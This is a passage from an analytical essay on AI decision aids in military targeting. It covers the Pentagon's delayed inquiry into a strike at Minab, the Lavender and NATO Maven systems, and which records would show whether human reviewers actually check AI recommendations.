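The Pentagon has mainly replied in public that the investigation continues. Cohen reports a dispute about a standard review after a strike. The first two stages, which include confirming whether the weapons hit the target, were complete within a week. Analysts usually examine all the imagery and other intelligence in the third stage, but nobody had ordered that stage by early July. A US official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace it, but one of CNN's sources replied that both reviews could have run at the same time. The official also said Central Command had held the inquiry's report since April because the failures went back years and needed more examination.

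President Trump has accepted that old intelligence or a mistake may have been responsible, but doubts that "there can be a conclusive report". In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision. His view is compatible with every account above, since a person can approve a strike without checking the evidence for it. Bloomberg reported that officials planned to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections, a plan also covered in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). As of 23 October the Pentagon had announced no release date. Its inquiry into the Vincennes became public in the year of the shooting.

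Nothing official attributes the strike to AI, and Erfan's headline goes further than the evidence. The leaks support only the claim that officials involved in the review think too much trust in Maven contributed, along with old data and staff cuts, and none of those officials has blamed a language model.

The secrecy also affects operations. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although the findings might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. The January 2026 memo defends fast adoption partly on the grounds that failures speed up learning, but that learning requires the system's users to hear about the failures.

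### Is human approval enough?

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 they were concerned that AI is taking a larger part in identifying and recommending targets while leaving people less time to intervene. Their concern covers both systems that only advise and weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The Minab accounts make the concern plausible, but testimony cannot establish how much time reviewers had or how they used it.

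Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, and a second system, Gospel, generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early reports claimed that officers had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, citing a 2024 report by Elizabeth Dwoskin. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement.

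Correcting the claim about seconds doesn't settle whether the checking was adequate, because the number of errors that remain depends on both the confidence threshold and the review. Suppose commanders accept names that the system rates 90 per cent likely to be correct, and the ratings are accurate. About 100 of every 1,000 names will be wrong. If reviewers catch half of these, 50 remain, and if they catch a tenth, 90 remain. Commanders could reduce the number by raising the threshold or by giving reviewers more time or better evidence. An outsider would need to know both the threshold and the catch rate to judge the result, and neither has been established in the dispute.

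### NATO's version

NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought its own version of Maven. NATO (2026) dates the system's "full technical operational capability" to 22 June 2026. According to Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, the alliance's military headquarters announced this on 30 June. The announcement appeared on the site of NATO's Joint Warfare Centre on 12 August, which is why some accounts date the milestone to August. In November, Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* still described the system as having initial capability.

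NATO's communications agency confirmed that Maven met the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations, and a security board cleared it for classified networks. Neither decision required evidence that headquarters using Maven make better plans. In March, Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of one of those headquarters, told Janes (2026) that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

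The NATO system can run different language models, including those of France's Mistral and America's Meta. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, it also automated the script and the opposing force's responses. This use is closer to planning than any described in the Iran reports, because a staff that gets enemy moves quickly can test more of its own moves. About 550 people have used the system at the Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), though the number of flaws that the automated opposing force exposed would be a more useful figure.

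One of NATO's safeguards takes no time from a hurried staff. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the AI chief of NATO's Task Force Maven, described it in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. A country that supplies an image can tag it "not for targeting", and the software then keeps it out of the targeting workflow. The tag stays with the data, unlike the analyst's note about Minab. But it works only if someone has attached it, and it only enforces a decision that a person has already made, so it does not find new errors.

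Lubecke also said that machines must communicate directly with each other and that "the human can only get involved when they have to", though humans must keep enough control to change the outcome of a fight. He was describing coordinating forces on a battlefield, where seconds matter. This principle would be a poor guide for a headquarters planning next week's operation.

Colonel Arnel David, who directs the task force, told Forces News that generals and admirals support the system, while a "frozen middle" of his peers prefer to stick with PowerPoint. He calls their attitude dangerous. Some of them may dislike change, but others may have seen the tool make mistakes. David's team could find out by asking them to record why they did not use it for a given task.

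### What is documented of China and Russia

There is little public evidence that opponents will decide faster, although this claim is part of the argument for speed. Citing a 2025 source, Kahn and colleagues write that China and Russia, like the United States, are experimenting with decision aids in their command structures, and that this shortens the time between detecting a target and firing at it. They do not report how much time China or Russia saves, or how often either country's systems are wrong.

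Experiments of this kind give other forces a reason to prepare, but they do not show that a brigade or a division should cut its reviews. In the worked example with two rival headquarters, whether both sides kept a long review depended on how much each hour of lead was worth. A planner who knows only that the opponent is experimenting cannot tell how much an hour is worth. A country could also get much faster at firing on targets while its staffs still took days to plan a campaign.

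Lubecke makes a related argument that soldiers in hostile countries now have combat experience of autonomous warfare that NATO lacks. He wants the alliance to make up for this by sharing data among its 32 members. His argument is a good reason to connect NATO's systems, but it has little bearing on how long a staff should spend looking for flaws in its plans.

### Records that would answer the question

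Armed forces publish how many targets they hit and how many people use their software. They rarely publish how long reviewers took to assess recommendations, how many they rejected, or what red teams found. Maven could probably record some of this automatically, while headquarters would have to collect the rest.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Time between a recommendation and the decision, and which evidence the reviewer opened | Whether people checked or only approved |
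| Recommendations accepted, changed and rejected, and how many of each later proved sound | Whether reviewers could tell good advice from bad |
| Warnings that officers overrode, with the name and the reason | Whether commanders ignored valid warnings |
| Results of tests with planted errors, at normal and at high tempo | The catch rate, and how far haste lowers it |
| Hours spent on wargames and red teaming before and after the tool arrived | Where the saved time went |
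| Red-team findings and the changes that followed | Whether challenge altered plans |
| When each order went out, and when the enemy acted | What an hour of delay really cost |

No single record would be enough. A commander who approves 98 of 100 recommendations may have excellent software or may not be reading them, and the rejection rate alone doesn't show which. Planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch can show whether they are reading carefully. If they find 12 of 20 false entries in a quiet week and 4 of 20 in a busy one, the headquarters knows that tempo is weakening its checks, and roughly by how much. Timing records would then show whether working faster in the busy week gained enough to justify the weaker checks.

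Forces have good reasons to keep some of this secret. An enemy who knew the confidence threshold for a strike could try to stay below it, and one who knew which errors reviewers miss could try to cause them. But totals reveal much less than individual cases, and congressional auditors can examine the details confidentially. In 1980, for example, Hart and Goldwater published the total number of conferences that command posts in the nuclear attack warning system had held over eighteen months.
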